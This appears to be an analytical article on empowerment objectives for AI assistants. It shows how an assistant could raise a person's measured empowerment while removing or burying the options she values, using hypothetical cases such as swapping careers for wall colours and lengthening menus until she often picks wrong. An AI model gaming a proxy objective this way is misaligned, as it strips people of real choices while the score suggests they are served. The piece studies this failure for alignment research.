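# Hollow option preservation: how an AI can score well on human empowerment while people lose the choices they care about

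## What an empowerment objective measures

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much control an agent has over its own future. Three researchers at the University of Hertfordshire proposed it in 2005 as a drive that might serve any animal or robot, whatever its body or task. Later researchers built AI assistants whose objective is to raise the empowerment of the person they work with, rather than their own. Such an assistant tries to keep many futures within the person's reach, without needing to know which of them the person wants.

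The number of futures a person can reach can stay the same or rise while the person loses the ones they care about. *Hollow option preservation* is a descriptive label for this failure (researchers do not seem to have settled on a name). How it can happen depends on what goes into the empowerment score.

### From actions to bits

A *state* is a description of how things stand at one moment, in as much detail as the modeller chooses. It could be the grid cell a robot occupies, or where a woman lives and what work she does. An *action* is something an agent can do in a state. It leads to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

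*Mutual information* ties actions to the states that follow them. Imagine an observer who has to guess the later state $S'$. Information theory measures the observer's uncertainty as entropy, written $H(S')$: one bit for a fair coin, three bits for eight equally likely outcomes, zero for a certainty. Now tell the observer which action $A$ the agent took. Some uncertainty may remain, written $H(S' \mid A)$, and the mutual information is the part that went away:

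$$I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S' \mid A)$$

Suppose a person sets a light switch up or down by tossing a coin. If the lamp always matches the switch, the mutual information between switch and lamp is one bit. If someone has cut the wire, it is zero. If the lamp ends up in the wrong state one time in ten, knowing the switch position still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the lamp, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

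As a measure of control this has a defect, which is that it depends on what the person happens to do. Someone who never touches a perfectly good switch gets a zero, because the lamp holds no surprises. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, the first of their two papers of 2005, got round the defect by taking the highest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could produce. Engineers call that maximum the *channel capacity*, and normally use it for the most that a noisy telephone line or radio link can carry. The paper treats the world as a line of this sort. The agent sends a message by acting for $n$ steps and then reads off what it can of the message through its sensors:

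$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S')$$

Here $A$ is the whole sequence of $n$ actions, $S'$ is the sensor reading at the end, and the maximum runs over all probability distributions $p(a)$ on action sequences. The maximum is zero when the agent has no control over what it senses. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv point out in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* that an agent with a hundred actions has no control if they all produce the same perceived result. Work on assistants generally replaces the sensor reading with the state of the world, so a person's empowerment is the channel capacity between her actions and later states.

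When chance plays no part, each action leads to exactly one state, so $H(S' \mid A)=0$ and the mutual information is just $H(S')$. If the person can reach $N$ different states, $H(S')$ is largest when all $N$ are equally likely, and its value is then $\log_2 N$. She could make them equally likely by picking one action sequence for each reachable state and choosing among those sequences at random, though this random choice is only a device for calculating the maximum. So in a deterministic world with a finite list of states, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct states within reach. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) also give this result in *Empowerment*, a survey of the early work on the measure. Every doubling of the number of reachable states adds one bit.

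Klyubin and his colleagues calculated empowerment for an agent on an infinite grid that can step left, right, forward or back, or stay put. It can reach 5 cells in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five, so its empowerment is 2.32, 3.70 and 5.93 bits respectively. They then added a box that the agent can push. The agent can still reach the same cells, but it can now end up in the same cell with the box in different places, and near the box its five-step empowerment rises as high as 7.79 bits. If the agent's sensor no longer includes the box's position, its five-step empowerment returns to 5.93 bits everywhere.

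That last step changed only the list of facts that distinguish one state from another; the box and the grid stayed the same. A person's reachable states depend on the description in the same way. A choice of paint for her living-room walls gives her new reachable states only if the description of her situation includes their colour.

Duplicate or unusable options do not change a person's empowerment. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that operates four doors for someone. Door A is too small for the person to get through, and door D leads to the same place as door C. Opening B and C raises the person's empowerment, and opening A and D as well adds nothing.

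### Why leave the person's goals out

Designers have often built assistants that infer a person's goal and help her reach it. These assistants can guess wrong, because people pursue their goals clumsily, do not always know what those goals are, and change them. Du and colleagues describe a simulated case where a wrong guess keeps the assistant from learning the person's goal. The assistant moves heavy blocks around a grid so that a simulated person can get to her goal. Unsure where the goal is, it puts a block on top of it. The person walks up to the block and stops, so the assistant learns nothing new, and both stay there until time runs out. An assistant that maximised empowerment would move the block, because a person stuck beside it can reach fewer places.

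*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) starts from an everyday problem. A programmer accepts a long stretch of suggested code, then spends time repairing the one part that rested on a mistaken assumption. The assistant could ask what she intends before it writes, but constant questions are also a nuisance. The paper favors an assistant that writes the parts that are obvious whatever her intentions are, and stops where she has a real decision to make.

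A more general argument, older than any of these assistants, is that being prepared is valuable even before anyone knows what for. Salge and colleagues ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes, even without a bottle to open and without working out how their lives might go with and without one. Klyubin and colleagues had made a similar point about the board game Othello, where a player with more available moves is better off, other things being equal. They summed up their proposal as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." A score built on this idea requires a model of how actions change the world, but it can be calculated without a model of what anyone wants.

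### What designers compute in practice

Channel capacity is hard to calculate outside toy worlds. Ellis and colleagues attribute this to the need to search over whole sequences of actions and to the difficulty of estimating mutual information when states are complicated or the horizon is long. Most working systems therefore use a proxy for it.

Du and colleagues simulate many futures and measure the spread (the variance) of their final states. Franzmeyer and Malinowski (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, reward an assistant for the number of states another agent can reach. For deterministic worlds, *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes a method that needs less computation, which is to try a sample of action sequences and count the different states they lead to. Myers, Ellis and colleagues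 (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, train neural networks to represent states and actions as lists of numbers. They use these to calculate how much more likely a given future becomes once one knows what the person just did.

This last method estimates *effective empowerment*, the mutual information between the person's actions and later states under her actual behavior. Empowerment itself is the maximum of that quantity over all the ways she could behave. Myers and colleagues compute effective empowerment at each moment for a state a random number of steps ahead, then add up the results over time, discounting later moments. This is more practical because an assistant can observe how the person actually behaves, but not how she would behave if she chose her actions to send as much information as possible.

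The two quantities can differ greatly. Someone with eight routes home who takes the same one every evening has three bits of empowerment and zero bits of effective empowerment. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a hiker at the summit of a mountain. She could walk down any of many trails, so she has high empowerment (which the paper calls *potential* empowerment) even if she stays where she is. To have effective empowerment, she has to walk down, by trails that end in different places. Ellis and colleagues also use effective empowerment as their objective. They approximate it with a language model's estimate of how predictable the next stretch of text is, reasoning that predictable text carries little information about what the writer will go on to do.

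Myers and colleagues prove a link between a person's effective empowerment and how much she gets of what she wants. Over a long enough horizon, her reward, averaged over everything she might find rewarding, is at least a certain multiple of the square root of her effective empowerment. The proof assumes that every state is reachable in the long run and that rewards fall evenly over the states, so that no state is more likely than any other to be the one she wants.

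Ji and colleagues prove a comparable guarantee for finite worlds when the unknown rewards favour no direction, but they show that it fails when some rewards are more likely than others. An agent can then be in a state with high empowerment and still be unable to adapt to the rewards that actually occur. Human rewards are usually uneven in this way, since far more people care about losing a job than about a shade of paint.

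### Counting goals instead of states

Heitzig and Potham think that a score for human power should be about attaining goals, and that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in those terms. The alternative they propose in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) might be called *goal-attainment power*.

In this scheme, a goal is the set of states in which the person would consider it achieved, and the *goal set* $\mathcal{G}$ contains every goal she might conceivably have. The assistant needs a model of how she would behave if she held each goal, but it does not infer which ones she has.

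The calculation starts with a single goal $g$. $C_g(s)$ is the person's chance of attaining $g$ from the present state $s$, discounted by how long it takes. It equals 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if the episode has ended and the goal does not hold. Otherwise, it is the average of $C_g$ over the possible next states, multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below one. With $\gamma=0.99$, a goal that the person is sure to attain in three steps has $C_g=0.99^3$, or about 0.97.

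The second step combines the chances for all the goals into one number:

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}} C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

The exponent $\zeta$ (zeta) is the *reliability exponent*. Heitzig and Potham derive this form from a list of requirements. One requirement is that the score should rise when some chance of success shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, which requires $\zeta>1$. They recommend $\zeta=2$. Another requirement, which they call neutrality, is that the score should depend only on the collection of chances, not on which goal has which chance.

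If a person can choose among $k$ goals and attain any of them with certainty, the sum is $k$ and the score is $\log_2 k$, just as with empowerment in a deterministic world. The exponent matters when outcomes depend on chance. An earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), compares a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses, each with two possible outcomes. The choice between certain outcomes gives a sum of 2 and a score of one bit. The choice between coin tosses gives four goals, each attainable with probability one half, so with $\zeta=2$ the sum is $4\times\tfrac14=1$ and the score is zero.

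Human error is accounted for in the model of behaviour, usually a *Boltzmann* model, in which people are more likely to choose better actions but sometimes make mistakes. A higher *rationality parameter* $\beta$ (beta) makes mistakes rarer. The 2025 version mixes this model with some habitual behaviour. If a person wants one of $k$ options, each a single action away, their chance of picking it is $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+k-1)$. This chance falls as $k$ grows, so a large enough number of options lowers the score. Channel capacity doesn't include this effect because its maximum is calculated as if the person never made mistakes.

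### When preserved options are hollow

An *option* is an outcome that a person could bring about. It is a *valued option* if she would mind losing it, given her current goals or goals she may plausibly come to have, and a *trivial option* if she would hardly notice its loss. Her *access* to an option is the chance that she would bring it about if she wanted it.

Hollow option preservation then has two conditions, both relative to some baseline, such as what would have happened had the assistant done nothing:

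- the measured score is no lower than at the baseline;
- the person's access to valued options is lower.

A person's access to the options she values can fall because the assistant removes an option, presents it among so many others that she picks the wrong one, or leaves it where she never notices it. The definition gives a clear answer when no valued option improves. If the assistant closes off one thing she cares about and opens up another, the definition does not settle whether her access has fallen on balance, so someone has to decide.

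The opposite failure is that an empowerment score can fall when people are doing what they want. Myers and colleagues mention a family that decides to have a child and thereby gives up many of its possible holidays. The family's empowerment falls, so an assistant built to maximize the score might get in the way. That would be a bad result, but it isn't hollow option preservation, because the score falls when the family loses options.

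In an invented example of hollow option preservation, a woman has eight options. She values three of them: keeping her job, moving near her mother, and retraining as a nurse. The other five are minor. The eight are alternatives, and each leads with certainty to its own end state. (If she could combine them freely, there would be many more end states.) An assistant then removes the three options she values and offers her eight colours for her walls.

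| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Valued options | 3 | 0 |
| Minor options | 5 | 5 |
| Wall colours | 0 | 8 |
| All options | 8 | 13 |
| Empowerment | 3.00 bits | 3.70 bits |

Goal-attainment power gives the same two figures if she makes no mistakes and the goal set lists each of the sixteen outcomes as a separate goal. If she sometimes makes mistakes, both figures are lower, but the larger menu still scores higher. With $\beta=4$, $\zeta=2$ and no discounting, she picks the option she wants 89% of the time from the menu of eight and 82% from the menu of thirteen. Moving from the smaller menu to the larger one raises her score from 2.65 bits to 3.13, even though her chance of becoming a nurse, if she wants to, falls from 89% to zero.

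## How the score can rise while valued options disappear

In the example of the woman and the wall colours, her empowerment after the change was 3.70 bits because she had thirteen options. Any thirteen options would give the same figure, whether they were careers or shades of beige.

### What renaming the outcomes does to the score

Channel capacity starts from a table of probabilities. The table has a row for each thing the person can do and a column for each later state, and each entry is the chance that the action leads to the state. Suppose someone swaps two column headings, so that "retrain as a nurse" stands above the numbers for "paint the walls magnolia" and the other way round. The entropy of the later state is

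$$H(S') = -\sum_{s'} p(s')\log_2 p(s')$$

This is a sum over the columns, so reordering the columns does not change it. The remaining uncertainty $H(S'\mid A)$ is an average of sums of the same kind, so it does not change either. The mutual information therefore stays the same, and so does its maximum over all the ways she might act.

Suppose there are two menus of $n$ options each, and a single action reliably achieves any option. A person values every option on one menu and none on the other. Renaming the options one for one turns either menu into the other, so a score that renaming doesn't change must be the same for both. If the score also rises with each added option, as empowerment does, then $n+1$ trivial options score higher than $n$ valued ones. This argument doesn't depend on bits or logarithms, so any other formula that renaming doesn't change will have the same fault. A fix must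 use information about the outcomes themselves, such as how much she cares about them, how they differ, or which of them she had before.

The Neutrality axiom deliberately keeps the names of goals from affecting goal-attainment power. Suppose the woman has a 90% chance of becoming a nurse if she tries, and a 10% chance of getting a shade of paint that the shop rarely stocks. With the reliability exponent $\zeta$ at 2, the two goals add $0.81+0.01=0.82$ to the sum inside the logarithm. If the two chances were swapped, the goals would still add 0.82. Heitzig and Potham accept this because they want the assistant to work from the structure of the world, meaning which actions lead where. They think a machine can infer this structure more robustly than what outcomes mean to people.

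Squaring each goal's probability favors reliable goals, which makes the problem somewhat worse. If someone has a 50% chance of becoming a nurse and a 90% chance of getting a common paint, the two goals add $0.25+0.81=1.06$ to the score. Shifting ten percentage points from nursing to the paint raises that to $0.16+1.00=1.16$. An assistant can therefore raise the score by making an easy goal certain while making a hard one less likely, and the hard goals are often the ones people care about.

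Discounting has the same effect. With monthly steps and a discount factor of 0.99, a three-year nursing course that she is sure to finish has a discounted chance of about 0.70, which the exponent turns into 0.49. Paint she can have on the wall next month gets 0.98, so the score gives the paint about twice the weight of the nursing course.

### Independent choices multiply

In the example, the wall colours were alternatives to everything else, but most real choices combine. If the woman can pursue any of her five minor options in a room of any colour, she has $5\times 8=40$ end states and 5.32 bits. Even if the assistant closed all but one of her original options and offered her the eight colours, she would have the same 3.00 bits she started with.

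Heitzig and Potham make this an axiom, which they call Composition Additivity. Suppose a person's world splits into two parts that do not affect each other, and each of her goals joins a goal for one part to a goal for the other. Then the two power scores must add up. Their formula satisfies the axiom because her chance of attaining both halves of a goal is the product of the separate chances, so the sum over all pairs of goals factorises:

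$$\sum_{g^1}\sum_{g^2}\left(C_{g^1}C_{g^2}\right)^{\zeta}=\Big(\sum_{g^1}C_{g^1}^{\,\zeta}\Big)\Big(\sum_{g^2}C_{g^2}^{\,\zeta}\Big)$$

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Empowerment in a deterministic world behaves in the same way, since $\log_2(mn)=\log_2 m+\log_2 n$.

A person who can reliably get any of eight careers has three bits of career choice. Three on-off switches have $2^3=8$ joint settings, which is also three bits. So if an assistant assigned her a career and installed three light switches in her house, her score would stay the same. A fourth switch would raise it by one bit. A phone with twenty on-off settings has just over a million configurations, so it counts for 20 bits, about as much as a free choice among a million careers.

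Human error reduces the gain from extra switches but doesn't always remove it. If she sets each switch correctly 95% of the time, each one adds $\log_2(2\times0.95^2)=0.85$ bits. Four switches add 3.41 bits, which is still more than the eight careers add. With $\zeta=2$, a switch raises the score as long as she sets it correctly more than about 71% of the time.

Additivity is a reasonable requirement on its own. It would be odd if a new porch light changed how much power a person had over her working life. But Additivity causes trouble when combined with Neutrality, because a bit then counts the same wherever it comes from.

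### One outcome or eight

Whoever writes the description of the world, or the goal set, decides what counts as one outcome or several, a question philosophers call *individuation*. "Repaint the living room" can be one goal or eight, one for each colour, and "Retrain as a nurse" can be one goal or several, one for each kind of ward. Splitting an outcome into variants raises the score even if nothing in the woman's life changes.

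Heitzig and Potham concede in an appendix that having to specify a goal set allows misspecification and manipulation, since some goals come in many more variations than others and some are much broader. In their conclusion they also warn that the training of the assistant's world model, the model's level of detail and the choice of goals could all produce "convenient" but inaccurate models, and so "wishful thinking".

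The appendix also has a remedy, which is to do without a separate list and make every state in the world model a goal. Where the world branches like a tree, so that only one path leads to each state, the score then follows a recursive formula:

$$2^{I(s)} = 1+\gamma^{\zeta}\sum_{s'}\Pr\big(s'\mid s,\pi(s,s')\big)^{\zeta}\,2^{I(s')}$$

The 1 counts the present state, which she has already reached. Each possible next state $s'$ adds whatever can follow from it, reduced for delay and for the risk that she tries to reach $s'$ by following $\pi(s,s')$ and fails.

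The wall colours can be scored this way, leaving out mistakes and discounting. An end state has nothing after it, so it contributes 1. The total is $1+8=9$ (3.17 bits) before the change and $1+13=14$ (3.81 bits) afterwards, so the score still rises. But if the eight colours are described as a single state, "walls repainted", the same action by the assistant brings the total to $1+5+1=7$ (2.81 bits), and the score falls.

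So the remedy moves the decision about what to count from the goal list to the state description. This helps somewhat, because nobody can then tamper with the goal list separately, and broad goals no longer compete with narrow ones. But it doesn't solve the individuation problem, and in one respect it makes it worse. Heitzig and Potham allow the same formula to be used when several paths lead to one state, in which case each goal is a possible continuation of the person's history. Suppose a person has three chores that she can do in any order, stopping whenever she likes. She has eight possible combinations of done and not done, or three bits, but sixteen possible histories, or four bits. The extra bit comes from distinctions such as whether she washed up before or after she hoovered.

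Using the most detailed description possible would avoid favouring some outcomes over others, but it would count every arrangement of the dust on her shelves as a separate state. Differences she would never notice would then make up nearly the whole count. A coarser description leaves out some differences, and choosing which ones to leave out amounts to judging what matters to her, even if the designer chooses them to reduce computation.

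### The economists' theorem

Economists ran into the same difficulty when they tried to measure how much freedom of choice a person has, as distinct from how much she likes what she ends up with. They compare *menus*, meaning sets of options from which a person may take one. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms that a ranking of menus should satisfy:

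- *Anonymity*: all menus with a single option offer the same freedom.
- *Strict monotonicity*: a menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- *Independence*: adding the same new option to two menus, or taking the same option away from both, does not change how they rank.

Pattanaik and Xu proved that together these force one to rank menus only by the number of options in them, though each sounds harmless on its own. In their summary, they call this the "naive principle" of counting.

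The woman's options illustrate how the axioms lead to this result. By anonymity, a menu containing only nursing offers as much freedom as one containing only blue walls. By independence, the two menus still offer equal freedom when "move near her mother" is added to both. Anonymity also implies that a menu containing only the move offers as much freedom as one containing only green walls, and this remains true when blue walls are added to both. Nursing plus the move therefore offers the same freedom as blue walls plus green walls, because each offers the same freedom as the move plus blue walls. The same steps work for menus of any size. By strict monotonicity, green and yellow walls offer more freedom than green alone. By independence, adding blue to both preserves that ranking, so three wall colours offer more freedom than two, and therefore more than nursing and the move.

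Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, loosened the axioms to find which one was behind the result, and concludes that it is anonymity. If an extra option only has to leave freedom no lower than before, one further ranking becomes possible, in which every menu is equal to every other. If, in addition, independence only has to hold when options are added, the possible rankings count options up to some fixed number and then stop. With a cap of eight, an assistant would gain nothing by offering more than eight wall colours, but eight wall colours would still rank equal to eight careers.

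The match with goal-attainment power is close. Heitzig and Potham require their score to be neutral between goals, to rise with each chance of success, and to satisfy its own independence condition. They prove that if unreachable goals must also make no difference, the score must depend on a sum with one term per goal, where the same function turns each goal's chance into its term. When every chance is zero or one, that sum is a count. Foster similarly observes that for menus, one would expect a sum in which each option has its own number, and that anonymity makes these numbers equal. Dropping anonymity therefore requires some other way to set the numbers.

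Under a ranking that needs no such numbers, one menu offers at least as much freedom as another only if it contains everything on the other. This rule cannot rank the woman's menus before and after the change, because each contains something the other lacks. Foster complains of the "severe incompleteness" of this rule and the "profound arbitrariness" of counting, and takes both as reasons to use information about which options are desirable.

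Amartya Sen had objected to the idea of a value-free measure before the theorem appeared. In *Freedom of Choice*, a lecture to the European Economic Association, Sen (1987) agreed with those who count options that having choices can matter for its own sake. He pointed out that standard consumer theory treats a shopper as no worse off if every alternative to her favourite bundle disappears. But he held that an overall measure of what a person is able to do and be has to weight the different abilities, and that the weighting is "inescapably evaluational". On that view, counting options also weights them, by giving each a weight of one.

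Sen also asked what a measure of freedom should count. Two people may own identical bicycles, but one has a disability and cannot ride. A measure based on possessions would rate their freedom of movement as equal. An empowerment score handles this example well because it counts the states a person can bring about, not the things she owns. However, it does not weight those states by how much she values them.

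*Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* examines Sen's suggestion that information about preferences should supplement the criterion of freedom of choice. The combined ranking is transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C) only if the person's preferences already agree with the freedom criterion wherever that criterion gives a ranking. Without that agreement, the combined ranking can still meet a weaker condition, in which strict rankings carry over but ties may not. A designer who adds preferences to an option count can therefore end up with a ranking that no single number represents.

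### When removal raises the score

So far, the assistant has no reason to take the careers away. If it had added the eight colours and kept everything else, the woman would have had sixteen options and 4.00 bits, which is better than 3.70. The relabelling argument shows that an assistant can remove valued options and make up the loss with trivial ones, but an assistant with unlimited means would have no reason to do so.

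As the number of alternatives grows, removing options leaves a smaller loss to make up. Removing three of eight options lowers the score by 0.68 bits, compared with 0.30 bits for three of sixteen and 0.004 bits for three of 1,008. With enough alternatives, the score gives almost no protection to any one of them. Adding independent switches does not have this effect, because by additivity they leave the value of the career choice unchanged.

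An assistant with limited resources, by contrast, can gain by removing a valued option, because such options often take resources to keep open. Suppose that holding open the nursing course ties up £4,000 of the woman's savings, and that each new wall colour costs £40. Giving up the course frees the money for a hundred colours. Her eight options become 107, and her empowerment rises from 3.00 to 6.74 bits.

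*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a general form of this situation. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but limited resources prevent her from increasing them all indefinitely. She gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of them. Her utility rises with every attribute, and the robot's objective rises with every attribute it mentions. The paper proves that if the robot's optimization converges, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could reduce an unmentioned attribute slightly, use the freed resources to increase a mentioned one, and score higher on its objective.

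Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four amounts, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, the system maximizes it by producing 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total value of 14.1.

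That loss is limited, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work out when the loss has no limit, meaning that the robot will eventually bring the person's utility down to any level, however low. This happens for every incomplete objective if two conditions hold. First, going far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable (formally, the set of feasible states above any given utility is compact). Second, some attribute that the objective leaves out must be able to fall far enough for its loss to outweigh the gains elsewhere. Under some technical assumptions, the first condition holds when each attribute has diminishing returns, meaning that the more there is of it, the less utility the person gets from spending further resources on it.

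An empowerment score only partly fits this model. The theorem is about attributes that the objective leaves out. The quality of a nursing course would be such an attribute if the description recorded only whether she could take one, and the assistant could then save money by switching her to the worst course available. The course itself does count in the score, but no more than a wall colour does. The assistant would gain by closing it only if that frees resources for a larger number of trivial options. The theorem also assumes that amounts vary continuously, whereas options come in whole numbers. It supports the mechanism better than it supports any estimate of how much harm such an assistant would do.

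Heitzig and Potham cite the same paper to explain why their assistant does not always take the highest-scoring action. They expect their measure to miss some subtle but potentially important aspects of power, which full maximisation might drive to undesirable values. Their assistant therefore chooses each action with a probability proportional to $2^{\beta_r Q}$, where $Q$ is the action's long-term score in bits and $\beta_r$ sets how strictly the assistant maximises. Suppose it can either swap career options for wall-colour options or leave things alone, and the swap scores 0.7 bits higher. It makes the swap 62% of the time with $\beta_r=1$ and 99% of the time with $\beta_r=10$. Lowering $\beta_r$ makes the bad choice less frequent, but the assistant is still more likely than not to make the swap at any positive setting.

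Both repairs that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider depend on information from outside the original objective. The robot can hold the unmentioned attributes at their present values, a requirement they call difficult when there are many unknown attributes. Or the person can keep revising the objective as the robot works, so that it covers whatever she now cares about most. This second repair is guaranteed to work only if the robot wastes nothing and does not change the world faster than she can respond.

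### The defence from long-run options

A weakness of the wall-colour example is that it treats every option as a dead end, when real careers, unlike paint colours, lead on to other things. Suppose that each of the woman's three valued options leads to ten later situations, while each minor option and each colour leads to only one. Looking that far ahead, she has 35 end states before the swap, or 5.13 bits, and 13 afterwards, or 3.70 bits. The swap now lowers her score, without anyone having to tell the assistant which options she valued.

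In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell bases his case for empowerment on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that very different final goals call for much the same means. Whatever people want in the end, he argues, wealth, health, knowledge and influence will help them get it. An AI that maximised people's long-run empowerment would protect those means, so it would not need a detailed model of human values. Cannell adds that the values that depart furthest from empowerment are also the most likely to drift as people change, so an AI that fixed on today's version of them could do great damage.

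This is the best answer to the relabelling argument. Relabelling outcomes leaves the score unchanged only if those outcomes have equivalent futures. Careers and wall colours usually lead to different futures, so an assistant that looks far enough ahead can tell them apart.

How much a choice of wall colours can add to the score depends on how states are described. If a state records only the present colour of the walls, eight colours contribute three bits however many times a person repaints. If states also record the past, as in the tree-shaped worlds of Heitzig and Potham, repainting every year for ten years gives $8^{10}$ possible histories. Without discounting, the full ten-year histories alone contribute 30 bits, while a career that opened up a thousand different futures would contribute about ten. A longer horizon therefore raises the score from repainting more than the score from the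 career.

The defence also covers only options that are useful for something else. Cannell grants that empowerment cannot be the only human value, or organisms would never mate. He names sexual attraction as the main exception, along with empathy, love and altruism. He counts fun as derived from empowerment. But even if evolution gave people a taste for fun because it made their ancestors more capable, people now want fun and company for their own sake, and would mind losing them even if the loss had no other consequences.

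In the example, moving near her mother fits this description. It might mean a smaller town and a lower salary, and so lead to only two later situations where staying would lead to ten. By Cannell's argument, she should keep the salary and the choices that come with it, since she can use them to move later. That works for options that will still be available later, but her mother may die before she moves. An assistant that had steered her towards staying would still have the higher score.

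## Adding choices until people cannot find the one they want

An assistant can keep every option a person values and still make those options harder to reach, by adding so many others that the person often picks the wrong one. The person's empowerment never falls when this happens, because it is measured by channel capacity, which does not depend on their mistakes. Heitzig and Potham note that an assistant maximising this measure would present people with as many options as possible.

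### A chooser who makes mistakes

Goal-attainment power does allow for mistakes, usually through the Boltzmann model. When a woman wants one of $k$ options and picks once, the model gives the option she wants a weight of $e^{\beta}$ and each of the others a weight of 1. Her chance of picking an option is its share of the total weight, so her chance of getting what she wants is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+k-1}$$

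With the rationality parameter $\beta$ at zero, she picks at random. With $\beta=3$, she is about twenty times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other single option, because $e^{\beta}$ is about 20. If there are four other options, she picks the one she wants about five times in six, but if there are ninety-nine, she is almost five times as likely to pick a wrong one as the right one.

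| Options | Chance she gets the one she wants | Empowerment | Effective empowerment | Goal-attainment power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 2.32 bits | 0.98 bits | 1.80 bits |
| 20 | 51% | 4.32 bits | 3.06 bits | 2.40 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 6.64 bits | 6.17 bits | 1.51 bits |

Of the three scores, only goal-attainment power (calculated here with $\zeta=2$ and no discounting) ever goes down.

Effective empowerment does worse than empowerment in this example, although it might seem safer because it depends on how the person actually behaves, mistakes included. When each pick leads to one certain outcome, the mutual information between pick and outcome equals the entropy of her picks, and mistakes make her picks harder to predict. The column assumes that she wants the same thing every time. If she never made a mistake, her effective empowerment would be zero for a list of any length, so every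 bit in that column comes from mistakes. An assistant that maximised effective empowerment one step ahead would score higher by confusing her.

### How long a list goal-attainment power allows

If each of the $k$ options is a separate goal, the sum inside the logarithm has $k$ equal terms, and the score is

$$I(k)=\log_2\!\left(k\,p_k^{\,\zeta}\right)=\log_2 k+\zeta\log_2 e^{\beta}-\zeta\log_2\!\left(e^{\beta}+k-1\right)$$

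An extra option raises the first term and also raises the last one, which counts against the score. Treating $k$ as a continuous quantity, the two effects balance when $1/k=\zeta/(e^{\beta}+k-1)$. Solving for $k$ gives

$$k^{*}=\frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

This is Proposition 7 in Heitzig and Potham, who conclude that their assistant will avoid overwhelming people. With $\beta=3$ and $\zeta=2$, the best number of options is 19.

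At that length she gets what she wanted about 53% of the time. Putting $k^{*}$ back into the formula for $p_k$ shows where the figure comes from:

$$p^{*}=\frac{\zeta-1}{\zeta}\cdot\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}-1}$$

The second fraction is close to 1 unless $\beta$ is small. So with $\zeta=2$, the assistant lengthens the list until she succeeds only slightly more than half the time. If she chooses more carefully, the list gets longer and she fails about as often. With $\zeta=4$, the best length falls to about six options and her success rate rises to about 79%. For her to succeed 90% of the time, $\zeta$ would have to be about 7, which would shorten the list to three options.

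The main reason given for $\zeta=2$ is a symmetry, and none of the reasons concern success rates. Someone who can bring about any of $k$ outcomes for certain scores $\log_2 k$. If chance picks among the $k$ outcomes whatever she does, she scores $(1-\zeta)\log_2 k$. Heitzig and Potham suggest reading the first case as an all-powerful person and the second as an all-powerful "nature", and want the two scores to be equally far from zero, which requires $\zeta=2$. They add that the matching version of channel capacity has a simple form at this value. A designer could accept these reasons and still be surprised that $\zeta=2$ implies a failure rate of nearly one half.

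In the earlier example, the woman starts with eight options and values three of them. With $\beta=3$, she gets the one she wants 74% of the time. The assistant then adds eleven wall colours and removes nothing, which the rule permits. Both conditions for hollow option preservation now hold, because her score rises from 2.14 to 2.40 bits while her chance of becoming a nurse, if that is what she wants, falls from 74% to 53%.

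A longer list is sometimes better. If she were equally likely to want any of nineteen things, a list of only five would give her what she wanted about 22% of the time, because the thing she wanted usually wouldn't be on it. With all nineteen listed, she would get it 53% of the time. Extra options are worth some mistakes if she might want them, and an assistant that doesn't know her goals can't rule that out. But in the example she would hardly notice losing any of the eleven colours, so their benefit doesn't make up for the mistakes they cause.

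The rule also limits only how many options the assistant offers. The formula for $k^{*}$ depends on $\beta$ and $\zeta$, but not on what the options are. Suppose thirty options are available, including her three. Cutting the list to nineteen raises her score slightly, from 2.33 bits to 2.40, and by the Neutrality axiom any nineteen give the same score. If the assistant chose them at random, it would keep all three valued options only 24% of the time. So a limit meant to stop options from being buried can give the assistant a reason to remove them, which empowerment never did in this setting.

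### What happens when the assistant misjudges people

The best length grows exponentially with $\beta$, so overestimating $\beta$ by one makes the list nearly three times too long. Suppose her $\beta$ is really 3. An assistant that takes it to be 4 offers about 54 options and expects her to succeed 51% of the time, but she succeeds 27% of the time. An assistant that takes it to be 2 offers six options, and she gets what she wants 80% of the time if it is among the six.

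The score changes little near its peak, even as she finds the option she wants much less often. Between 10 and 40 options it stays within 0.2 bits of its maximum, while her success rate falls from 69% to 34%. This matters because Heitzig and Potham's assistant maximises only softly, at a strictness set by $\beta_r$. Suppose its whole objective is the list's score and it can choose any length from 1 to 1,000. With $\beta_r=1$, nineteen is still the most likely single length, but the assistant offers more than nineteen options 93% of the time because so many longer lists have respectable scores. With $\beta_r=10$, its typical list has about two dozen options. Soft maximisation was supposed to protect people from flaws in the measure, but here it weakens the measure's only limit on the number of options.

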